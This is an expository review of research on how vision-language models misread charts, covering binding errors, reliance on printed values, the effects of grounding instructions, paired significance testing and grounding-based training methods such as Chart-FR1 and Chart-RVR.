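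Wang and colleagues present 30 reasoning questions that all six of their sample models got wrong, and they sort the 180 wrong replies by type. Counting their entries gives 158 factual mistakes, 15 failures to follow instructions and 7 misread words or numbers. For 21 of the 30 questions, the answer is printed in the chart, and 108 of the 126 mistakes on those questions are factual.

These 2024 models could therefore usually read the text, at least on these questions. But the selection favours mistakes that all the models share. It would leave out a question where only one of the six misread a label.

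"Factual mistake" covers choosing the wrong panel, following the wrong line and misjudging a height, so the replies themselves are more informative. One question is which two variants of the LSTM, a type of neural network, first bring the training loss below 0.1. The correct answer is MomentumLSTM and SRLSTM. All six models' replies included MomentumLSTM, but three paired it with RMSPropLSTM and three with AdamLSTM. These names all apparently come from the legend, so every reply met the grounding instruction, but all six scored 0.

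Another question asks for the y-axis label of the subplot where the blue dots form the smallest clusters. The answer is "Hα", the name of a spectral line. Claude 3 Sonnet replied "Hz" and InternVL Chat V1.5 replied "Ha". Both seem to have found the right panel but misread its label, and Wang and colleagues class both replies as text recognition errors. Reka Core and IDEFICS 2 replied "RV [m/s]", correctly reading a label from the wrong panel. Reka Core said it had taken the label from the second subplot.

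Models have the same problem with numbers. The highest accuracy on the Fashion-MNIST dataset in one chart is 94.0, but GPT-4o answered 99.1% and added that the value was "explicitly written in the chart". IDEFICS 2 also gave 99.1, and two other models gave 99.4. Models are unlikely to invent the same three digits independently, so both values are probably accuracies printed for other datasets.

Some of the descriptive questions produced similar errors:

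- Asked for the range of a colour bar, four of the six models subtracted 0.8 from 2.3 and answered 1.5. The arithmetic is right, but no colour bar applies to that subplot, and the numbers probably belong to another one.
- Asked to list the labels in a legend, five models included "Unknown Vals", which seems to be a heading above some of the labels.

The first case on the descriptive list asks for the title of one panel in a large grid, and every model shown gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues cite it as an example of a question that requires finding the right subplot first. A wrong title is a binding error if it is printed above another panel, but the model could also have misread the title or made one up.

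On descriptive questions, accuracy fell by 10% to 30% for proprietary models and by 30% to 50% for open ones when a figure had six or more subplots. Finding the right subplot is probably part of the difficulty. But CharXiv limits every image to 1,024 pixels on its longer side, so more subplots usually also mean smaller text. Accuracy on reasoning questions had no clear relationship with the number of subplots.

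### When the nearest label is the wrong one

*TerraArt* (Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu, 2026) tested whether models attach labels to the right marks, using charts whose labels the models could mostly read. Its main test uses contour plots, whose lines join points of equal value, like the height lines on a hiking map. Point A lies inside two nested rings, which are the only lines with printed values. The model must say whether A is higher or lower than most of its surroundings.

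Suppose the inner ring is at 900 and the outer one at 890. The values rise towards A, so A is higher. If the number printed nearest to A is 890, a model that wrongly assigns it to the inner ring will place A in a hollow and answer "lower".

Every plot has two versions with the same lines, the same two numbers and the same correct answer. In the control version, the inner ring's number is near A. In the conflict version, the outer ring's number is near A and the inner ring's number is farther away. Each number still sits on its own line, so a model that matches numbers to lines correctly should do equally well on both versions. "Higher" and "lower" are correct equally often, so guessing would score 50%.

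| Model | Control | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82% | 21% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 73% | 29% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 24B | 66% | 35% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 59% | 42% |

GPT-6 Luna's 21% on the conflict version is too low for guessing, and only the position of the labels differs from the control version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to 50% on the conflict version, but it probably wasn't guessing either, since it scored 96% on the control version. More probably, it followed the nearest label on about half of the plots. Two of the authors answered a sample of the questions without being told which version they had, and they answered correctly 107 times out of 108. They knew what the test was about, so ordinary readers might do somewhat worse.

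Kawakatsu and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They had the open models transcribe the two numbers and kept only the plots on which a model read both correctly in both versions. The drop remained significant in seven of the eight models they could test, and Mistral's accuracy on these plots fell from 77% to 30%. The drop also persisted in most models when the question included instructions to find the innermost ring and the next one outward, so these models had not simply taken the question to be about the nearest number.

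The conflict version moves the wrong label closer and the right label farther away. In a follow-up test, Kawakatsu and colleagues kept the right label at a fixed distance from A and moved the wrong one away in steps. Accuracy rose in 11 of 12 combinations of model and line, and for the open model Qwen3.8 27B it rose from 20% to 62%. It never exceeded 64%, even when the right label was nearer than the wrong one, so the right label's distance also affects accuracy.

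Magnifying the area around A raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the conflict version to 99%. The two Claude models improved to 93% and 81%, but still did significantly worse than on the control version. The magnified image leaves out lines far from A, which may explain part of the gain, since enlarging the whole image helped Sol less.

The answer to the contour question, "higher" or "lower", is not printed on the chart. A version with weather charts is closer to CharXiv's number-in-chart questions because both possible answers are printed. It asks which of two pressures belongs to the smallest labelled ring around A, so the model has to match the right number to the ring. Gemma-4 31B fell from 91% to 48% when the wrong number was nearer, and eight of the ten open models had a significant drop.

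The scatter plot questions ask which of two named groups a point belongs to. All seven models tested did worse when the other group's name was nearer to the point. That name was also one of the two possible answers, so seeing it nearby could have prompted the models to choose it. Four of the models still did significantly worse when the name was replaced with a code that was not a possible answer.

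For line charts, the same replacement removed the drop in every model, so Kawakatsu and colleagues do not count these charts as evidence. This limits how far the study applies to CharXiv, where many questions are about lines. Most charts also name their lines in a legend, where an entry is usually not close to any particular line.

On maps of real Japanese terrain, all five models tested were less accurate when the wrong label was nearer. Label placement also affected models' answers about whether a trail crossed a certain height. Accuracy on that question fell by 11 to 46 percentage points in seven of ten open models.

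It is less clear how often the problem matters on maps not designed as tests. When a plotting program placed labels by its default method, 78% of the points inside a labelled ring were nearest to a label from a line other than the innermost labelled ring around them. But for only about 6% of the points did the nearest label belong to the next labelled line outward, which is the case the main test covers. On a small set of natural conflicts, only one of ten open models was significantly less accurate than elsewhere. The commercial models answered only the contour plots.

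Supplying the correct value did not eliminate the errors. Some open models could call a tool that returned the value of the innermost labelled ring. On plots where the tool had returned the right value for A, Gemma-4 31B still scored 71% on the control version and 48% on the conflict version. Training on 20,000 contour plots removed the drop between control and conflict scores on contour plots in three of four runs, but did not reliably remove it on chart types missing from the training data.

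### Taking the printed numbers away

Attachment is also necessary when a chart prints a number above each bar, but the reader no longer has to estimate the bar's height from the axis. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models*, measured how much models relied on such numbers. They drew 1,000 small datasets, each with at most five data points, as several kinds of chart and asked the same ten types of question about each chart. The table gives average accuracy on bar charts with and without printed values.

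| | Values printed | Values not printed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 53.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.5% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 68.0% | 59.1% |
| People | 98.4% | 96.2% |

GPT-4o lost 32 points, while people lost about 2. Part of GPT-4o's loss could come from the grading, which accepted an estimated value only if it was within 5% of the true one. But its accuracy at putting the bars in order, which requires no estimate, also fell from 78.3% to 36.0%. People can sort five bars by looking at their heights, whereas GPT-4o seems to have relied on sorting the printed numbers.

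Zhang and colleagues also examined where errors arise by blanking out one small region at a time in 100 bar charts and measuring how much the model's output changed. Without printed values, InternVL2, an open model, relied on the right parts of 86 charts but gave a wrong value for 34 of those. With printed values, it relied on the right parts of 92 charts and gave a wrong value for 13 of them. Printed values therefore mainly helped the model read the right part of the chart correctly, and only slightly helped it find that part.

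Printed numbers can also cause binding errors. For a chart of holiday activities, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 gave the share of travellers who go shopping as 0.411 in all ten attempts. The correct share was 0.763, and 0.411 appears to be the value for visiting historical locations. When InternVL2 was asked about historical locations, it used the neighbouring bar, for fine dining, and answered 0.4. The grader allows a 5% margin for imprecise estimates, so it marked 0.4 as correct despite the binding error.

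Printed numbers also help less on charts with more data points, where a model has more wrong numbers to choose from. GPT-4o's accuracy fell for every chart type as the number of data points rose towards 20, and it fell most steeply for bar charts with printed values.

All these scores are out of date, because the main comparison used models from 2024. Current models probably depend less on printed values, but they still have difficulty reading values from an image. Without tools, Claude Fable 5.1 failed more than half of the Chartography tasks. That benchmark doesn't compare the same charts with and without printed values, so its results don't show how much of the old gap remains.

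A new comparison should also prevent models from using what they know about the subject to guess values. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), models have to give the exact y-axis value of a bar in a chart labeled with made-up words, which makes such guesses useless.

### Printed answers and printed evidence

CharXiv's answer types record whether the answer is printed in the chart, not whether the evidence for it is. If a chart with bars labeled North and South also printed their values, 48 and 31, above them, a model could tell which bar is taller from the text alone.

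*ChartMuseum* has 1,162 questions about charts from 184 websites, sorted by the kind of reasoning they mainly require. Its researchers wrote every question without help from a language model. They avoided questions whose answer would be an estimated number, so the answer to even a visual question is often a name or a labelled tick. The table compares questions that a model can answer almost entirely from text with those that depend mainly on visual features.

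| Model | Text questions | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.6% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 68.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 31.8% |

Every model in the table scored at least 34 points lower on the visual questions. People answered 56 of 57 sampled visual questions correctly, so those questions were reasonable. Because the two groups contain different questions, the visual ones may be harder in other ways, but a second experiment supports the distinction.

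In that experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first transcribed all the text in a chart without knowing the question, then answered from the transcript alone. On the older ChartQA benchmark it scored 74.1% this way, compared with 87.4% when it saw the charts. On ChartMuseum it scored 15.2%, compared with 61.3%. Most ChartQA questions therefore required little beyond the printed text, and a good score on them is weak evidence that a model can connect that text to the shapes around it.

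ChartMuseum examines 50 errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that needed at least some visual reasoning. In 28% of cases the model selected the wrong objects, for example by confusing legend colours, and in 26% it compared objects wrongly. Another 28% involved the wrong position or value on an axis, often because the model matched a bar or point to the wrong tick label. Only 2% were errors in handling text. In a few of the axis errors, Gemini estimated values incorrectly on questions that could be answered by comparing heights. GPT-4o similarly struggled to sort bars without numbers.

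These are 2025 models, and the best current ones would score higher, but models released in late 2026 still labeled a contour line with the nearest number when that number was wrong. Printed text helps a model most when it contains the evidence as well as the answer, because the answer alone only narrows the choice to a few labels, and the model must still work out which one is right.

To measure how often models pick the wrong printed text, benchmarks could list all the text in each figure and check whether each wrong answer is on the list. A wrong answer that is on the list, such as "South", is probably a binding error, and one that isn't, such as "Sales by Region", is probably an invention. The check would misclassify some misread labels, such as "Hα" read as "Hz", but it would separate two kinds of error that CharXiv's grading combines.

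## Whether instructions alone change the errors

A search found no published run of CharXiv with and without its grounding instruction, so the instruction's effect is still unknown.

The nearest test on CharXiv's own questions is the ChartHal comparison, in which removing the permission to reply "Not Applicable" cut one model's score on unanswerable questions from 76% to 1.4%. So a line in the prompt can have a large effect when it offers a reply that the model would otherwise rarely give. A grounding instruction, by contrast, only narrows the choice of answers, so it has no effect on a model that was going to answer with a printed label anyway.

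### Rewording a prompt and changing the task

Merely rephrasing a chart prompt makes little difference to scores. *Pixtral 12B* (2024), Mistral's report on its multimodal model, used a language model to write ten versions of one explicit prompt. Across those versions, the ChartQA scores of the four models tested had standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.8 points. *Aligned Multi-View Scripts for Universal Chart-to-Code Generation* (2026) tested three models with three wordings of a request for code that redraws a chart. No model's score changed by more than 0.3 points on any of the three measures.

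Scores move much more when the prompt changes how the model has to reach its answer. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) lists results on ChartQAPro when models are prompted to answer directly, to reason step by step, or to write a program that computes the answer.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6% | 55.8% | 48.1% |
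| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.9% | 53.7% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 37.7% | 41.7% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 35.6% | 37.2% | 18.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 23.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 24.7% | 15.2% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 11.1% | 25.4% | 23.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 12 points and lowered Phi-3.5-Vision's by more than 9. These models are old, but a grounding instruction could also help one model and hurt another. It specifies where to find the answer, which is a bigger change than rephrasing the question. A test on a single model therefore wouldn't settle much.

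### Rules about the form of the answer

CharXiv's instructions also set the answer's format, for example by requiring full names and commas between terms. Deleting a whole instruction would remove both the format rules and the grounding requirement, so separating their effects requires knowing how much the format rules alone change errors.

*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) compared 61 prompts on ten models, using three multiple-choice benchmarks about images and videos. The two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did worse when they had to reply with only a letter and better when they were allowed to reason. Step-by-step prompts did not help the eight open models. Structured formats such as JSON lowered the open models' accuracy but not that of the proprietary models.

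A low score under a format rule might only mean that the grading program couldn't find the answer. Ismithdeen and colleagues checked for this by hand with GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-38B on one benchmark. The program and the hand check agreed on the letter chosen more than 99% of the time, so for those two models at least, the prompts seem to have changed the answers themselves.

CharXiv's grounding instruction applies only to the final answer, so the model can reason first. The instruction should therefore avoid the main problem that Ismithdeen and colleagues found for proprietary models, although a stricter rule, such as "reply with the label only", might cause it.

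### Telling a model to use only the image

One of the 61 prompts comes close to a grounding instruction. It tells the model to "focus strictly on the image(s)" and base its analysis solely on their content. This prompt lowered the average accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro compared with the simplest prompt, although most of the other prompts raised it.

The paper claims in its recommendations that directing a model to the image improves accuracy, but in its results for the open models, this prompt scored slightly below the simplest one. Neither group of models showed a clear gain.

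The loss for the proprietary models may not carry over to charts. One of the benchmarks, MMMU-Pro, covers 30 academic subjects, and a question about a circuit or a painting can require knowledge that the image doesn't contain. A model that followed the instruction would lose points on such questions. CharXiv's annotators wrote questions that a reader can answer from the chart alone, so the same instruction should lower scores less on CharXiv.

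Multiple-choice accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a model invents content, since a model that picks from four options can't make up a title. Another of the prompts adds three options, including "Evidence not sufficient to answer", but every question has a correct answer among the original four. Choosing an added option can only lose points, so the test could detect over-refusal but could never reward a model for declining to invent something.

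### Checking a false value against the chart

A grounding instruction is more useful if the model detects when its own reasoning departs from the chart. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested this in *Seeing Is Not Checking* on ten open-weight models that write out their reasoning before answering. They put one false sentence at the start of the reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue with the image still available.

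Their 3,000 questions included 1,000 about charts from ChartQA. One asks for a company division's combined revenue for 2019 and 2020. The correct answer is $0.46 billion, but the false sentence misstates the 2019 figure so that the sum comes to $0.57 billion.

Lyu and colleagues counted only the questions that a model answered correctly both without an added sentence and with a true one. When the added sentence was false, the models still answered those chart questions correctly 69.1% of the time on average and gave the false value 19.8% of the time. In the other 11% of cases, they gave a different answer or ran out of space. An added sentence with no factual content left 96.0% of the answers correct, so the false value caused most of the errors, rather than the interruption.

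The averages combine models with very different results. Gemma-4-26B recovered on 98.5% of its chart questions, whereas ERNIE-4.5-VL recovered on 38.7% and adopted the false value on 49.8%.

Recovery was lower on photographs, at 49.8%. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a false chart value contradicts the printed evidence and leads to a less typical result, while a wrong colour in a photograph is as plausible as the right one. Reading the printed evidence from an image was still part of the difficulty. When the researchers replaced each chart with a table of its data, average recovery rose from 69.5% to 78.7% on questions the models could answer in both forms.

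They then tried putting "Looking at the image" before the false sentence and, separately, following it with "Let me check this condition against the image." The next table covers 500 of the chart questions, again keeping only those each model could otherwise answer. The last column gives the percentage of correct answers when the checking sentence followed a true statement.

| Model | False value alone | "Looking at the image" | False value, then check | True value, then check |
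|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.4 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 99.8 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 91.1 | 83.7 | 92.5 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 86.1 | 69.8 | 90.1 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 82.7 | 79.6 | 72.6 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 79.6 | 67.7 | 88.6 | 93.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 79.5 | 83.3 | 81.3 | 90.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.3 | 45.8 | 86.0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.2 | 48.1 | 77.0 | 87.4 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 44.8 | 33.0 | 71.9 | 88.4 |
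| Kimi-VL-A3B | 43.3 | 34.4 | 58.0 | 80.6 |

The phrase "Looking at the image" lowered recovery in nine of the ten models. Seven of the drops were statistically significant, ranging from 7.5 to 16.5 points. Models seem less likely to recheck the image after a phrase implying that they have already looked at it. Some models in CharXiv's examples similarly described a wrong answer as "explicitly written". The result suggests that if a grounding instruction prompts a model to say it has found the text, that statement could make a wrong answer harder to correct.

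The checking sentence helped eight of the ten models, and average recovery rose by about 9 points. But when the added statement was true, accuracy fell from 100% to about 90% on average, and to 78% for Qwen3.6-35B. Lyu and colleagues call this over-correction, because the models began to treat correct steps as doubtful.

Part of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because the 100% comes from the way they selected the questions, and any second run would lose a few. On the full set of chart questions, the score fell 4 points when the sentence with no factual content was added, so perhaps 6 of the 10 points are due to the checking sentence. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen3.6-35B, which kept 98.9% of its answers after the empty sentence. In one example, this model confirmed a true value against the chart but then answered the wrong question, giving "True" when it had been asked for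 a difference.

Both additions were in the model's thinking, whereas a grounding instruction is in the user's prompt, and location affects the results. On 250 chart questions, moving the false sentence into the prompt raised average recovery from 73.1% to 89.5%, but lowered Gemma-4-26B's from 98.7% to 86.8%. The experiment therefore can't be used to predict what CharXiv's instruction does, but it does show that telling a model to check can replace one error with another, even on charts. Lyu and colleagues got more reliable results from fine-tuning the model itself.

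### The missing experiment

A direct test would give a model each of CharXiv's 440 public text-in-chart questions twice, once with the original instruction and once without the sentence about printed text. Everything else should stay the same, including the rules about commas and full names. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) applies this principle when it removes the image or the question but keeps the answer options and the output format. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) comes closer to the proposed test. It compares models' accuracy on eye charts with and without a rule in the prompt, and sorts their wrong answers by direction.

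A format rule doesn't have to mention printed text. *EncQA* (2025), a benchmark on the visual encodings used in charts, tells models to answer "using only a single number" when the answer is numeric. A rule like this would keep the replies short in both runs.

The number-in-chart questions are less suitable for this experiment, because some of them can't be answered as the grader expects unless the instruction asks for the nearest printed tick. Removing the instruction would then measure the effect of not telling the model about that convention.

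A third run should replace the grounding sentence with a filler sentence, because adding any sentence can affect the answers. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, a sentence promising to examine the image carefully raised accuracy on photographs from 81.7% to 84.8%. Running each prompt several times would also show how many answers change by chance.

### A paired test on 440 questions

Suppose that removing the instruction makes 30 right answers wrong and 14 wrong answers right. The model has lost 16 correct answers out of 440, so its accuracy has fallen by 3.6 points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the answers whose grade changed:

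statistic = (30 − 14)² / (30 + 14) = 256 / 44 ≈ 5.8

If the instruction made no difference, the answers that changed would be equally likely to do so in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 would then have a probability of about 0.016, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Pairing the results by question makes a large difference. Suppose the model got 352 questions right with the instruction and 336 without it. A test that treated the two runs as using unrelated sets of questions would give a p-value of about 0.19, and the effect would look like noise. The paired test removes the variation that comes from the same questions being hard in both runs.

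Testing several models requires a stricter threshold for statistical significance. Lyu and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare charts with data tables. GLM-4.1V-9B recovered on 93 questions only with the table and on 61 only with the chart. After they corrected for the 30 comparisons in their study, the p-value was 0.098, so they couldn't count the difference as significant.

The strongest current models may also make too few mistakes for an effect to be measured. If only 12 answers changed, at least 10 would have to change in the same direction to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. A mid-sized open model that still makes many mistakes would be more informative.

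### What the total would miss

Accuracy alone wouldn't show whether the instruction had led to fewer made-up answers. The next table gives two hypothetical outcomes for the same 440 questions. In both, the instruction raises the number of correct answers from 336 to 352.

| Result | With the instruction | Without it, outcome A | Without it, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 352 | 336 | 336 |
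| Unsupported answer | 8 | 40 | 10 |
| Binding error | 62 | 42 | 62 |
| Over-refusal | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Misread text | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Format failure | 4 | 6 | 18 |

In outcome A, the instruction removes 32 unsupported answers but adds 20 binding errors, so the model invents less but often gives the wrong label instead. In outcome B, the instruction has almost no effect on invention and mainly stops the model from phrasing right answers in a way that the grader rejects. The gain is 3.6 points in both cases, but only outcome A would support the claim that grounding instructions reduce made-up answers.

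McNemar's test on correctness also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. If the model answers "Sales by Region" without the instruction and "North" with it, and both are wrong, the question doesn't affect the test statistic. Running the test again on whether each answer is unsupported addresses this. In outcome A, 34 questions might have an unsupported answer only without the instruction and 2 only with it. The statistic would then be 32² / 36, or about 28, which is very strong evidence of an effect.

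Something similar happened outside chart reading. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tests language models that decide whether to flag a text as harmful. In one comparison, it swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On the WildGuard benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's false alarms fell from 12% to 6%, while the share of harmful texts it missed rose from 27% to 33%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, its accuracy would not have changed.

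Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews 116 works and argues for separate measures of faithfulness to the source, factual correctness and the share of questions answered. In his example, a passage names the previous holder of an office, so copying that name is faithful to the passage but wrong about who holds the office today. A binding error on a chart is similar, because the answer copies text printed in the chart but is still wrong.

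*PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) measures how well models extract numbers from charts by comparing two unlabelled sets of values. Carstensen points out that this doesn't check whether a value was assigned to the right series. The score therefore wouldn't change if a prompt caused a model to swap the values of two series, such as North and South.

Sorting the errors takes most of the effort. Even with a list of each figure's printed text, a person or a judge model would have to decide the doubtful cases. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) warns that a new prompt for the judge changes only how errors are labeled, which shouldn't be confused with the change in errors that a new prompt for the tested model can cause. The judge's prompt should therefore stay fixed, and the judge shouldn't know which instruction the model received.

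Over-refusals are easier to identify. In Stanford AIMS Lab's collection, one reply to a descriptive question about tick spacing is "Not Applicable", although the ticks are 0.2 apart.

All 440 questions have answers, so they don't test how a grounding instruction affects unanswerable questions, where it could do the most harm. Adding the instruction to ChartHal's questions about missing data, with and without permission to decline, would show whether the instruction stops a model from inventing an answer or only makes the model choose a printed one.

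## Whether training models to ground reduces unsupported answers

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chart-FR1*, tested both prompting and training as ways to get the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to ground its answers. When prompted to quote printed text and draw boxes around the relevant parts of the chart while it reasoned, the model scored 43.0% on CharXiv's reasoning questions, compared with 42.6% for an ordinary step-by-step prompt. After training in the same format, it scored 46.6%.

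There are two common ways to train a model to ground its answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked examples that contain evidence as well as an answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The program can reward anything it can check, such as a correctly copied data table.

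After training to ground its answers, a model may score higher because it misreads fewer bars or matches labels to the right lines more often, even if it makes up as many answers as before.

### Learning from examples with boxes

RefChartQA (2025) is a dataset of 73,702 chart questions with boxes around the elements that support each answer. Its developers took the questions from ChartQA and a related set whose answers come from short programs. To find the evidence, they matched words in the question and answer to the chart's labels, or traced which values a program had used. When both methods failed, they had GPT-4o-mini choose the elements, and kept its choice only if it also answered the question correctly.

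They then fine-tuned five models to give boxes with their answers, and report that grounding raises accuracy by over 15% and reduces hallucinations. The full results are much more mixed. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning, with TinyChart tested in two modes.

| Model | Human-written questions | Machine-written questions | Program-based questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniChart | 58.3 → 51.4 | 92.9 → 88.5 | 72.2 → 64.5 |
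| ChartGemma | 82.5 → 71.2 | 94.0 → 94.7 | 80.4 → 72.1 |
| TinyChart, writing programs | 86.4 → 86.0 | 97.0 → 96.2 | 93.0 → 95.4 |
| TinyChart, answering directly | 59.0 → 76.4 | 94.5 → 96.6 | 66.9 → 82.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 51.0 → 54.3 | 79.3 → 89.5 | 40.3 → 63.3 |
| DocOwl 1.5 | 56.3 → 59.8 | 95.1 → 94.3 | 49.1 → 68.4 |

Only four of the 18 changes exceed 15 points. Eight are losses, and the average is a gain of about 3 points.

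The baseline also makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from grounding. The "before" scores seem to come from the models as released, so fine-tuning added both boxes and about 56,000 more questions like those in the test. Fine-tuning a copy of each model on the same questions without boxes would have separated the two effects, but the developers report no such comparison. Even after its large gain on human-written questions, TinyChart scores 10 points lower than it already could by writing programs.

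The developers didn't measure hallucination separately. They infer the reduction from accuracy and a few examples, most of which show other kinds of error. In one, TinyChart needlessly divided two numbers and answered 2.05 when the correct answer was 40. In another, which looks like a binding error, it gave "Backpack/book/lunch-box" as the third most popular item of 2013. After grounding, it correctly gave "Shoes".

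The models also did not reliably learn to find the evidence. After fine-tuning, TinyChart answered 76% of the human-written questions correctly but boxed all the right elements for only 49%. It therefore gave a correct answer with wrong or incomplete evidence for at least 27% of the questions.

### Separating the boxes from the extra training

*ChartPoint*, by Xu, Du and colleagues, includes a comparison much closer to the one RefChartQA lacks. They started from charts with known plotting code and no printed values. A language model wrote a question about each chart and split the solution into steps. For each step that required looking at the chart, the model edited the code to print a special character at the right place. Text recognition software then located that character in the redrawn chart to position a box. The process kept 19,200 of about 67,000 charts. Experts judged the boxes acceptable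 in 91 of 100 sampled cases.

In some training exercises, the model predicts a box. In others, it continues from a copy of the chart with the earlier boxes drawn on it. The next table gives accuracy on ChartBench, whose charts also lack printed values, so a model has to estimate them from the axes.

| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 61.7% |
| General chart questions | 60.4% | 62.7% |
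| General questions, then written steps | 60.8% | 63.0% |
| General questions, then steps with boxes | 62.6% | 66.0% |

Training with boxes and written steps raised Qwen2.5-VL's score by about 3 points more than training with written steps alone, and Qwen2-VL's by 2 points more. This is reasonably good evidence that practice in locating things helps a model read values, although the comparison isn't perfectly matched because the training data with boxes also includes extra kinds of exercises.

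The benefit depends on the starting model. Xu and colleagues also trained two models that were good at charts but poor at locating objects. The models' ChartBench scores changed by only −0.3 and +0.3 points.

One of the printed examples asks for a company's revenue in the United States, which was 62.16. Two much larger models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, did not draw the requested boxes, and one answered 110 and the other 120. The trained model boxed the relevant parts and answered 60. In another example, the correct value was 117.5 and all three models answered 121, although the trained model had boxed the right label and point. Because 121 is within the 5% tolerance, readers couldn't tell from the score that the boxes hadn't helped.

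### What the rewards check

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Chart-FR1 on 6,400 examples with quotations and boxes, then used reinforcement learning on 30,000 questions. The model writes several replies to each question, and training makes a reply more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

For the chart in which the North bar reaches 48 and the South bar 31, a model might write four replies to the question of which bar is taller. Two are "North" and score 1 each, and two are "South" and score 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct replies have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

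Chart-FR1's reward is 1 point for a correct answer, up to 0.1 for the required format and up to 0.1 for evidence that doesn't repeat itself. The reward does not depend on whether the quoted words appear in the chart or whether the bounding box surrounds them. A reply with a correct answer and an invented chart title as evidence could therefore earn the full 1.2 points. The training encourages accurate quotations only to the extent that they lead to correct answers.

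Pan and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CharXiv reasoning | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.5% | 61.0% |
| Worked examples only | 40.8% | 62.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 42.0% | 64.7% |
| Both, without quotations | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Both, without boxes | 43.2% | 65.2% |
| Both, complete | 46.6% | 67.1% |

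On CharXiv, the model trained without quotations did no better than the untrained one. Each CharXiv score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the averages are more reliable. They fell by 2.6 points when training left out quotations and by 1.9 when it left out boxes, so some of the overall gain seems to come from practice in citing evidence.

The supplement to *Chart-FR1* prints six of the worked examples, and three of them correct a binding error. In one, the untrained model gave 1320 as the value for Event 5, a number printed for a different event. The revised reasoning gives 1290, which is printed next to the correct bar. Training on such corrections could well reduce binding errors.

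A fourth example may teach the model to settle for the closest printed label. The question asks about a variable called "menus.amountMax", and the untrained model replied that the heatmap contained no such data. GPT-5, which wrote the revised reasoning and had access to the reference answer of 1.0, called the reply mistaken and used the value for "Maximum Menu Price". The two names probably refer to the same variable, but a model that learns this habit will make binding errors when the data really are missing. Pan and colleagues report no separate results for unanswerable questions.

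### Rewarding a correct data table

Chart-RVR, the system that Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, built on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, has more demanding rewards. The model must name the chart type, rebuild the underlying data as a table, write out its steps and then answer. Its total reward is:

reward = format + length + answer + λ₁ × (chart type + table) + λ₂ × (similarity to reference steps)

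The two λ values are weights. A program scores the table by comparing its column headings and cells with the chart's real data. If the model's table for the two-bar chart has the right headings but gives North as 43, it gets full credit for the headings and three-quarters of the credit for the cells. This penalizes a misreading directly, which Chart-FR1's reward can't do. However, the formula only counts how much of the real table the model reproduced, so an extra row for an East bar that doesn't exist wouldn't lower the reward.

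A text-embedding model measures how close the steps are in meaning to a reference solution. This checks whether the steps follow a sensible procedure, but not whether each number in them is correct.

On CharXiv's reasoning questions, the 3-billion-parameter version of Chart-RVR scored 34.3%, 4.7 points higher than the 29.6% scored after supervised fine-tuning. But Pan and colleagues measured the same starting model at 31.3% with no chart training. Unless the two teams' test conditions differed a lot, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score, and Chart-RVR's gain over the original model is closer to 3 points.

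Rewarding intermediate results can make a large difference to what a small model learns. On EvoChart, a set of real-world charts not used in training, the model scored 38.9% when Sinha and colleagues rewarded only the format, length and answer. Adding the rewards for chart type and table raised the score to 51.7%, and adding the reward for similar steps raised it to 53.4%.

### Counting the numbers with no support

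Sinha and colleagues also measured hallucinated numbers, which are closer to unsupported answers. They extracted the numbers a model cited in its first three steps and counted a number as hallucinated if it wasn't within 5% of any value in the chart's data table.

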